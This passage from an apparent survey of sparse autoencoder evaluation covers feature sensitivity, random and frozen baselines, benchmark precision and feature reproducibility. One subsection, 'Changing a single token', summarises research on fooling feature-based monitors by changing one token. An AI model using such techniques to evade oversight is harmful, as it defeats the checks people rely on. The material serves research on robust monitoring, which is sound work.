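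In tests of a million-feature dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, most features did well on sensitivity, the share of the new texts on which a feature fired. But sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the automated interpretability score. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

These results would mean little if the new texts were poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people rate 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature. These were mixed with real activating passages and unrelated texts, and the raters didn't know which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. The sample is small, but it suggests that poor imitation doesn't explain most of the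 misses.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, showed the same trend. Absorption, which also grows with width, probably contributes. But Paulo and colleagues found that wider dictionaries get higher interpretability scores. This is probably because narrower features are easier to describe. A developer who looked only at the scores would see steady improvement while sensitivity fell.

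The true decline could be larger or smaller, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens or often stopped firing when the passage was shortened. These filters removed 51% of the features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. They would have excluded a feature for one of the rarest concepts in the Sonnet dictionary, which appear about once in 12 million tokens.

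### When rewording silences a feature

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such misses in TopK SAEs. They paraphrased sentences and checked whether the features that fired on the original still fired on the paraphrase. On layer 8 of GPT-2, they increased both the width from 3,072 to 12,288 features and k, the number of features the SAE keeps active, from 32 to 128. The sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while features that fired at least half the time stayed above 0.95.

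Across SAEs trained with every combination of three widths and three values of k, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497. Width made a difference of only about 0.02. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so the less reliable SAEs would have scored better on the usual measures of quality.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the cutoff in TopK SAEs, where a feature can stop firing because others overtake it, even if its own score hardly changes. With a larger k, the scores around the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. One feature ranked last of the 128 kept, 0.022 above the cutoff, then fell to 155th and stopped firing after a paraphrase that preserved the meaning. Features closest to the cutoff stopped firing 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

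An added training term penalises the SAE when a feature that is active on the original text is displaced by other features on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The gain was much smaller on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and there was none on Gemma 2 9B.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite effect: average sensitivity rose with L0, the number of active features. Their main dictionaries use JumpReLU, where stronger features can't displace a weaker one, which may explain part of the disagreement. But a comparison that included TopK SAEs showed the same trend, with more noise. The tests also differ, because Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors over a whole text before checking which features fired, although the SAE was trained to reconstruct single-token activations. Their "rare"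 features also fire on 0.5% to 5% of vectors, which would be very common in a dictionary with millions of features. It is therefore unclear whether raising L0 would increase or reduce sensitivity in the largest dictionaries.

### Averaging over features or over activations

A dictionary's overall score is usually the unweighted average over a random sample of its features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind objected to this in the post that proposed a penalty on dense features. The average gives a feature that fires on every third token the same weight as one that fires once in a million tokens, although someone reading the model's activity sees the first far more often.

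They illustrate the problem with a deliberately useless dictionary. Suppose 99,000 of its features each respond to one particular pair of adjacent tokens, and 1,000 unreadable features fire on every token and do nearly all of the reconstruction. If the readable features score 1 and the others 0, the plain average is 0.99. Yet on any token, about 1,001 features fire and only one of them is readable. The remedy is to weight each feature's score $s_i$ by its firing rate $p_i$:

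$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The weighted score for this dictionary is about 0.001.

The weighting made a difference with real SAEs too. The team compared several designs with 131,000 features on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Plain averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted scores of nearly all designs fell as L0 rose. The exception was SAEs trained with the penalty against dense features, whose scores began to rise at high L0. Smith and colleagues couldn't explain this, and they warn that the penalty might break an unreadable dense feature into several rarer, equally unreadable ones.

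They recommend reporting both averages. The weighted average is better for judging how much of an ordinary passage a reader could understand, but it is almost useless for judging a feature for a rare behaviour such as deception, which may be the feature an auditor cares about most.

### One description, many features

A description can be accurate without distinguishing its feature from similar ones. The label "position in the line" would fit all ten features that track character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although each covers a different range of counts.

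*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measured how often different features have the same label in a public set of 722 hand-labelled features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The set has only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appears on 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label still leaves the equivalent of about seven equally likely features to choose from.

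The figure of 82% probably overstates the problem for dictionaries in general. The most common labels nearly all concern grammatical number or gender, so the collection seems narrow. It also combines two models and many layers, and representing plural nouns at several layers may be useful. Repeats within one layer are harder to justify, such as the ten features at a single location that share the label "she". The researchers' notes also preserve some distinctions between features with the same label, recording, for example, that one "plural nouns" feature fires in algebra.

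McCann did not test machine-written descriptions, but he expects them to collide even more often. His method could miss these collisions because it counts only labels with identical wording. A model that writes a full sentence for each feature may rarely repeat one exactly, even when its sentences don't distinguish the features.

Ordinary scoring can't detect when a description fits several similar features equally well, because the scorer only has to distinguish passages that activate the feature from random text. McCann proposes testing each description against the features most similar to the one it describes. The scorer would see two passages, one where only the described feature fires and one where only a similar feature fires, and pick the one that matches the description. Given the label "plural nouns", it would do no better than chance if both features respond to plural nouns. With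 eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, the test would take about 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection.

### Changing a single token

Anyone who uses features to monitor a model must also consider people trying to evade the monitor. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted a search method that attackers use to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. They tried to switch a chosen feature on or off by replacing or appending only one token.

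The attack worked on over 60% of the features Li and colleagues selected from a 131,000-feature dictionary for layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, and on about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. It consistently failed only at switching on the features with the lowest activations, many of which may be dead. Li and colleagues also switched off several features with clear labels on Neuronpedia.

The model itself seemed to change much less. Linear probes on its activation vectors could still detect, for instance, whether a prompt was harmful. Across three models and four subjects, the attacks raised the share of cases the probes missed by at most 4.5 percentage points. This mismatch is a serious problem for a monitor that relies on individual features, although the probes tested only broad properties of a text. A more specific feature might have correctly stopped activating if the attack replaced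 the relevant token.

Ordinary rewording affected individual features less. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, none of the selected features switched on or off, but the overlap between the sets of most active features fell to around 70%. The features that changed were probably among the weaker ones, which would fit what Huang and colleagues found near the TopK cutoff. A single strong feature may therefore be a more reliable guide to a text than the full list of its active features, unless someone is deliberately trying to manipulate that feature.

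### Describing a feature by its effect

All of these scores concern the text that activates a feature, but some features are easier to recognise by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple pattern, and its description had a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. To describe this feature from its inputs, an explainer would have to work out when the model is about to mention reputation, which could require reproducing much of the model's computation.

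Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring for features like this. The model writes one continuation normally and another with the feature artificially active. A scorer model reads each text and estimates how likely the proposed description is, and the score is the average increase in that estimate from the intervention. Comparisons are only fair between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat the same few words, which would make almost any feature easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

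Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that were harder to describe from their inputs tended to be slightly easier to describe from their effects. Discarding every feature with a low fuzzing score would therefore remove some that clearly affect what the model writes.

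## Testing features against random networks and random dictionaries

A feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned in training. Researchers check for this with null tests. They remove the thing a score should detect and see whether the score falls. In one test, they replace the trained language model with a network that has random weights, where SAE features should score worse if they reveal what the model learned. In another, they compare the SAE with a dictionary of random directions, and the SAE should score higher if it has found the right directions.

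If a score stays high for a random network or a random dictionary, it is poor evidence for the original features. Those features may still be correct.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, or about 262,000 for the largest model, with 32 active per token. They compared the trained models with four alternatives:

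- the original network before its first training step
- a network with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the table that turns each token into a vector) left in place
- a control that kept the trained network but fed it fresh noise in place of every token, so that a word never had the same vector twice

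Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing, which tests whether a description picks out the right tokens. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's scores were near chance. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other on reconstruction measures than either was to the control. The gap in description scores between trained and random networks was wider for small models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

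The untrained random networks scored well when given meaningful input, but the control, which had all the trained weights, scored poorly without it. The score therefore seems to depend more on the text than on what the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve structure already present in their input. Suppose a token's vector is the sum of a few ingredients from a long list, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the ingredients' directions and $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

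$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but $\mathbf{z}$ is as sparse as before, so an SAE may still recover it. Real layers also apply nonlinear steps, which may add structure. In toy experiments, passing either word vectors or pure noise through a small random network made them easier to reconstruct from a few features. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a full language model.

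The features themselves did differ. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches or running shoes. To measure this kind of simplicity, Heap and colleagues computed how widely a feature's strongest activations spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

where $q_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy $H$ of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained networks had features that covered many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

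A feature for "trainers" in a random network is real, because the network carries the identity of each word and the SAE recovers it. But a high description score isn't evidence of a learned concept. This also applies to single-word features in a trained model, which could have been there before training began.

### Recovering planted features

Random networks can't show whether an SAE finds the right directions, because nobody knows the right directions for them either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with known directions. They placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match the data. To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the most similar decoder direction.

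When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds almost nothing to the average error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn it.

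Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did best because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is a little surprising, since the true number of active features varied from sample to sample, which BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to. Training problems may explain part of the gap. The space was also very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features produce interference of about 0.45 along any other direction, nearly half the strength of a typical feature.

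*SynthSAEBench* is a less crowded and more structured test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is, and some features tend to be active together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have fewer features than the models themselves.

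No SAE design recovered the features perfectly. The best, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 score of about 0.88 when each of its features was used to detect the closest true feature. Linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The probes were trained with labels, which SAEs don't use, but their scores show that the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

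Better reconstruction again didn't mean better features. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, had the highest explained variance but poor recovery. As the space became more crowded, their explained variance rose while their recovery fell, apparently because they reduced the error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

*SynthSAEBench* ranks Matryoshka SAEs best, but when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same artificial data, Matryoshka came last and TopK first. *SynthSAEBench* didn't include TopK, and the two rankings use different measures. *SynthSAEBench* pairs each SAE feature with a different true feature and averages over the pairs, so an SAE with 4,096 good features can score well even if 12,288 true features have no match. Korznikov and colleagues average over the true features, so each one the SAE misses lowers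 the score. Differences in training could also have affected the rankings.

Both tests assume that every feature is a straight direction. A design that fails them is unlikely to do better on a real model, but one that passes might still fail on curved features or on other structure that nobody thought to include.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues replaced parts of the SAE with random values and trained the rest. They used three baselines:

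- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when each feature should fire.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when a feature fires are random, but the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.

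They trained dictionaries with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy and RAVEL, a test of targeted edits, measure how well the features work in practice.

| | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12: explained variance | Probing, one feature | RAVEL | Llama 3 8B, layer 16: explained variance | Probing, one feature | RAVEL |
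|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAEs on all three measures. The main claim, that baselines match trained SAEs, is based on the best baseline score for each measure: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse on RAVEL, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probing.

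Trained SAEs reconstruct activations clearly better than SAEs with a frozen decoder or encoder. With JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer of Gemma, explained variance was about 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.61 with a frozen encoder, against 0.85 for the trained version. Across the two models and three layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better than a frozen version in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each version had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that trained and frozen versions perform equally well.

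The soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary came closest to the trained one on feature descriptions, where GPT-4o-mini's descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.88 and 0.90 respectively. The frozen encoder did far worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, though that is still a lot of readable features for a dictionary that did not learn which patterns to respond to.

### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

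The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but it has considerable room to learn. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a feature's random starting direction and $\mathbf{t}$ a useful direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training can move the feature to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$$

This keeps the required similarity with the starting direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, and leaves 36% of the squared length for training to change. The feature then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the useful direction, compared with a typical value of about 0.02 for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space.

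Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 starting directions has a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen dictionary must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation rules out a decoder direction that exactly matches an arbitrary concept, but not one with a similarity of 0.6, and the encoder's weights are unconstrained.

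They also tried tighter limits on the same layer of Gemma. Adding the fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start gives a fuller picture:

| Minimum similarity with the start | Squared length free to learn | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
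| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Making just 10% of the decoder directions' squared length trainable raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and RAVEL from 0.562 to 0.681. The small learned part therefore seems to account for much of the performance, and calling this baseline random is misleading. Korznikov and colleagues have a stronger case that the scores can miss randomness. The decoder directions in the 0.8 row are still mostly random, yet RAVEL doesn't distinguish them from fully trained ones.

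They chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 only 5% of the way through training, when most decoder directions were still close to where they had started. They hypothesise that this is "lazy training", in which the usual measures improve most before the directions have moved very far.

### What sparse probing and RAVEL reward

For sparse probing, Korznikov and colleagues used the SAEBench version, which uses texts labelled for properties such as profession, sentiment and programming language. For each concept, it selects the features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a simple classifier on only those features and measures its accuracy. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

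A large dictionary has an advantage here even if its directions are random. With 73,728 random directions in Gemma's space, the one closest to a given concept would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09, more than four times the typical value. This match arises by chance, but the similarity is real and will hold on new text. Choosing the best of many weak detectors after seeing the labels yields a fairly good one. A score of 0.69 is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned a feature for the concept.

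The difference is clearer with five features per concept. On layer 12 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.849, the frozen decoder 0.797 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.723. It is hard to see why the trained dictionary's best five features would be so much more informative if training merely rearranged a random dictionary.

RAVEL tests whether features can change one fact without disturbing others. It uses labelled examples to select the features linked to a fact, such as a city's country. The model then receives a sentence about Paris, and the test copies the activations of those features from "Tokyo" into "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes (cause) and how often the others stay the same (isolation).

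An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 on this average, because it would fail completely on cause and succeed completely on isolation. On Llama, one of the frozen JumpReLU dictionaries collapsed, with an explained variance of 0.000 and probing accuracy at exactly chance, but it still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. At layer 19 of Gemma, every BatchTopK version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Similar scores at these layers mostly show that none of the dictionaries supported good edits. The comparison is more informative at layer 12 of Gemma, where the fully frozen versions scored well below the trained one.

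Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the design and each baseline on every measure. This gap is more informative than the raw score if the measure is precise enough to detect it.

### The precision of the benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times with different random seeds on one unchanged SAE, a 65,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Any difference between the runs had to come from the test. He then calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

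| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |

The 0.029 gap between the trained and frozen decoders on single-feature probing is therefore within the noise of one run of the test. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three training runs, but their trained SAEs also varied from run to run. The version of the test with 113 datasets would be better for repeating the comparison.

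A test can give precise scores without measuring how well an SAE recovers the true features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* and compared their scores on artificial versions of the tests with how well they had recovered the true directions. Probing did reasonably well on tasks that combined several true features, where its rank correlation with recovery was 0.55 when the probe used one SAE feature and 0.82 when it used 16. It distinguished SAEs less well when scores were near the maximum. When the task was to detect one true feature using 16 SAE features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

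Two other tests in the suite failed, and Chanin recommends using neither. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased examples, such as data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the gender features are switched off. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions, but it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on this test. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one class damages only the classifier for that class. At the standard setting, its scores had a correlation close to zero with recovery. When more features were switched off, scores on both tests fell as an SAE trained for longer.

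He couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because the first needs real text and the second needs a real language model. For both, comparison with the frozen dictionaries remains the main test of whether a good score is meaningful.

Small improvements to SAE designs are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and tracked 34 metrics during training. Only seven metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

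### Chance matches and false discoveries

Searching a dictionary for features related to a behaviour can also turn up features that match only by chance. Suppose none of the 73,728 features in the Gemma dictionary is related to sarcasm, and a researcher tests each one for a correlation with sarcastic text at a significance level of p = 0.001. About 74 will pass by chance, and the researcher may well find a few with plausible labels among them.

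Keeping the chance of even one false match below 5% would require a stricter cutoff, with p below about 0.0000007 for each feature, and this would also discard many real but weak relationships. Researchers usually compromise by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among the features that pass. If 500 features passed and 74 of them were chance matches, that share would be about 15%.

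Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied one such method, called knockoffs, to sentiment in film reviews. He started with a dictionary of 32,768 features for layer 3 of Pythia 70M and kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. The method then works as follows:

1. For each feature, generate an artificial copy that is correlated with the other features in the same way as the original but carries no extra information about sentiment.
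2. Train a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 originals and copies, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
3. Subtract the size of each copy's weight from the size of its original's weight to get a score $W_j$.
4. Select every feature whose score is at least $\tau$, the lowest cutoff that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le 0.1$$

A feature with no information should score below its copy as often as above it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. Enkhbayar's cutoff selected 129 features, so at most 11 others could have had equally large negative scores.

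He concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The second conclusion doesn't follow. The method limits false matches but doesn't measure how many real ones it misses, and the classifier may drop a good feature because another carries the same information. A feature for camera angles could also be valid but carry no information about sentiment. He treats features with strongly negative scores as misleading, although uninformative features should produce such scores under this method.

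The 10% limit is also unreliable. It requires copies statistically interchangeable with the originals, but Enkhbayar drew his from a Gaussian distribution. SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero, while Gaussian copies can be negative and are almost never zero. Even with perfect copies, the limit would apply to the average over many repetitions, and he used one random seed. The only accuracy he reports, 77.4%, is for the sentences used to train the classifier.

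The method would be difficult to scale up because it needs more labelled examples than features and, for the Gemma dictionary, would have to estimate about 2.7 billion correlations. Selecting the most active features first makes the calculation manageable but favours dense features, so it would probably exclude a feature for a rare behaviour. Seven of Enkhbayar's top ten features fire on more than half of the inputs.

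Knockoffs guard against correlations that exist only in the sample, so they don't replace a frozen dictionary as a control. A random direction that lies partly along the model's sentiment direction carries real information about sentiment, and it could pass the knockoff test on every new set of reviews.

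## Whether the same features return when training is repeated

A direction that overlaps with the model's sentiment direction only by accident is unlikely to reappear if researchers retrain the SAE from different random weights. Retraining is therefore a simple check for artefacts. It needs no labels or written descriptions, but it needs a rule for deciding when features from two dictionaries match.

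### Matching features between dictionaries

If two SAEs start from different random weights, feature 500 in one has no connection with feature 500 in the other. Researchers therefore compare decoder directions, and usually count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so a match at 0.7 is almost never an accident. But the match can still be loose, because a similarity of 0.7 means the two directions are about 46 degrees apart.

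Many-to-one matching pairs each feature with its most similar counterpart, even if several features share it. One-to-one matching uses each counterpart only once and chooses the pairs that maximize total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can do efficiently. If one dictionary has two nearly identical features for commas and the other has only one, many-to-one matching finds a good match for both, while one-to-one matching leaves one of them with a poor match.

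With $N$ retrained SAEs to compare against, researchers can estimate a reappearance probability for each feature:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The term inside the sum is 1 if the $k$-th retrained dictionary contains a match and 0 if it doesn't. A feature with a match in 57 of 95 other dictionaries has a reappearance probability of 0.6.

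### Retraining from a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

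Most features either had a close counterpart in the other dictionary or were paired with an unrelated feature. Some of those without a close counterpart were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss useful features.

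Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs to see whether the unmatched features would appear in further runs. About 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as SAEs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, and relatively few features were in the middle of the range. They call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 other dictionaries) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (no more than four matches). For this setting, the paper reports the stable share as both 45%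 and 52%, and the unstable share as both 8% and 10%. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

### Why the estimates differ

An average reappearance probability of 0.75 means that two of these dictionaries share about 75% of their features on average, so the figure can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The choice between one-to-one and many-to-one matching explains very little of the gap, because each team tried both methods and got nearly the same result with either.

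The encoder probably explains more of the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, but two features can add the same direction to the reconstruction and fire on different tokens. Paulo and Belrose's rule is designed to reject such pairs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports results under both kinds of rule.

The two teams also took activations from different places, one from an MLP's output and the other from the residual stream. The choice of model seems less important. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of features were stable and 10% unstable on a version of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features at layer 7. Their model and width were close to Paulo and Belrose's, but their result was much more favourable.

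The SAE's design matters too, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed with dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

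The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible features and the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between training runs with L1 SAEs than with TopK SAEs. In TopK SAEs, both teams found that allowing more active features made the dictionary less reproducible.

Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of features shared between training runs fell as dictionaries grew, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. The number of reproducible features can still rise. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found that widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the stable share from 56% to 48% but raised the number of stable features from about 9,200 to about 31,600. The same increase in width had a larger effect at layer 7 of Pythia 160M, where the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. Neither team tested a dictionary wider than about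 131,000 features, so the shares for the wider dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 could be much higher or lower.

### What unstable features look like

In the main GPT-2 experiment, unstable features fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. Many unstable features responded to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor" or "wr". Stable features more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automated descriptions of unstable features, but in only 11% of those for stable features. From the description alone, GPT-5 correctly judged in 88 of 100 cases whether a feature was stable, compared with about 50 expected from guessing.

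To test how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in how often the two kinds fire. Removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and only slightly worsened the model's predictions, while removing far fewer stable features did more damage. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in one passage in a million would hardly affect them.

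The directions of the unstable features occupied about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features. The subspace that best fitted the unstable features from one run fitted those from another almost as well. This suggests that the SAEs divide the same region into different features, as they can with a circle.

Some of the overlap is unsurprising, because a region of 450 to 500 dimensions is most of the space. Even a randomly chosen 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65% of a typical vector's squared length. Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise the unstable directions of one SAE. It worked almost as well on another SAE, with an F1 score of about 0.7 on both.

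Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 scattered throughout the space and 20 confined to a single plane. Retrained SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Crowding directions into a small region can therefore cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature in a language model.

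Reappearance also distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than automated description scores do. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still had high description scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Stable features in the trained model therefore seem to depend on something the model learned, not only on the text or the SAE's design.

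### Combining several runs

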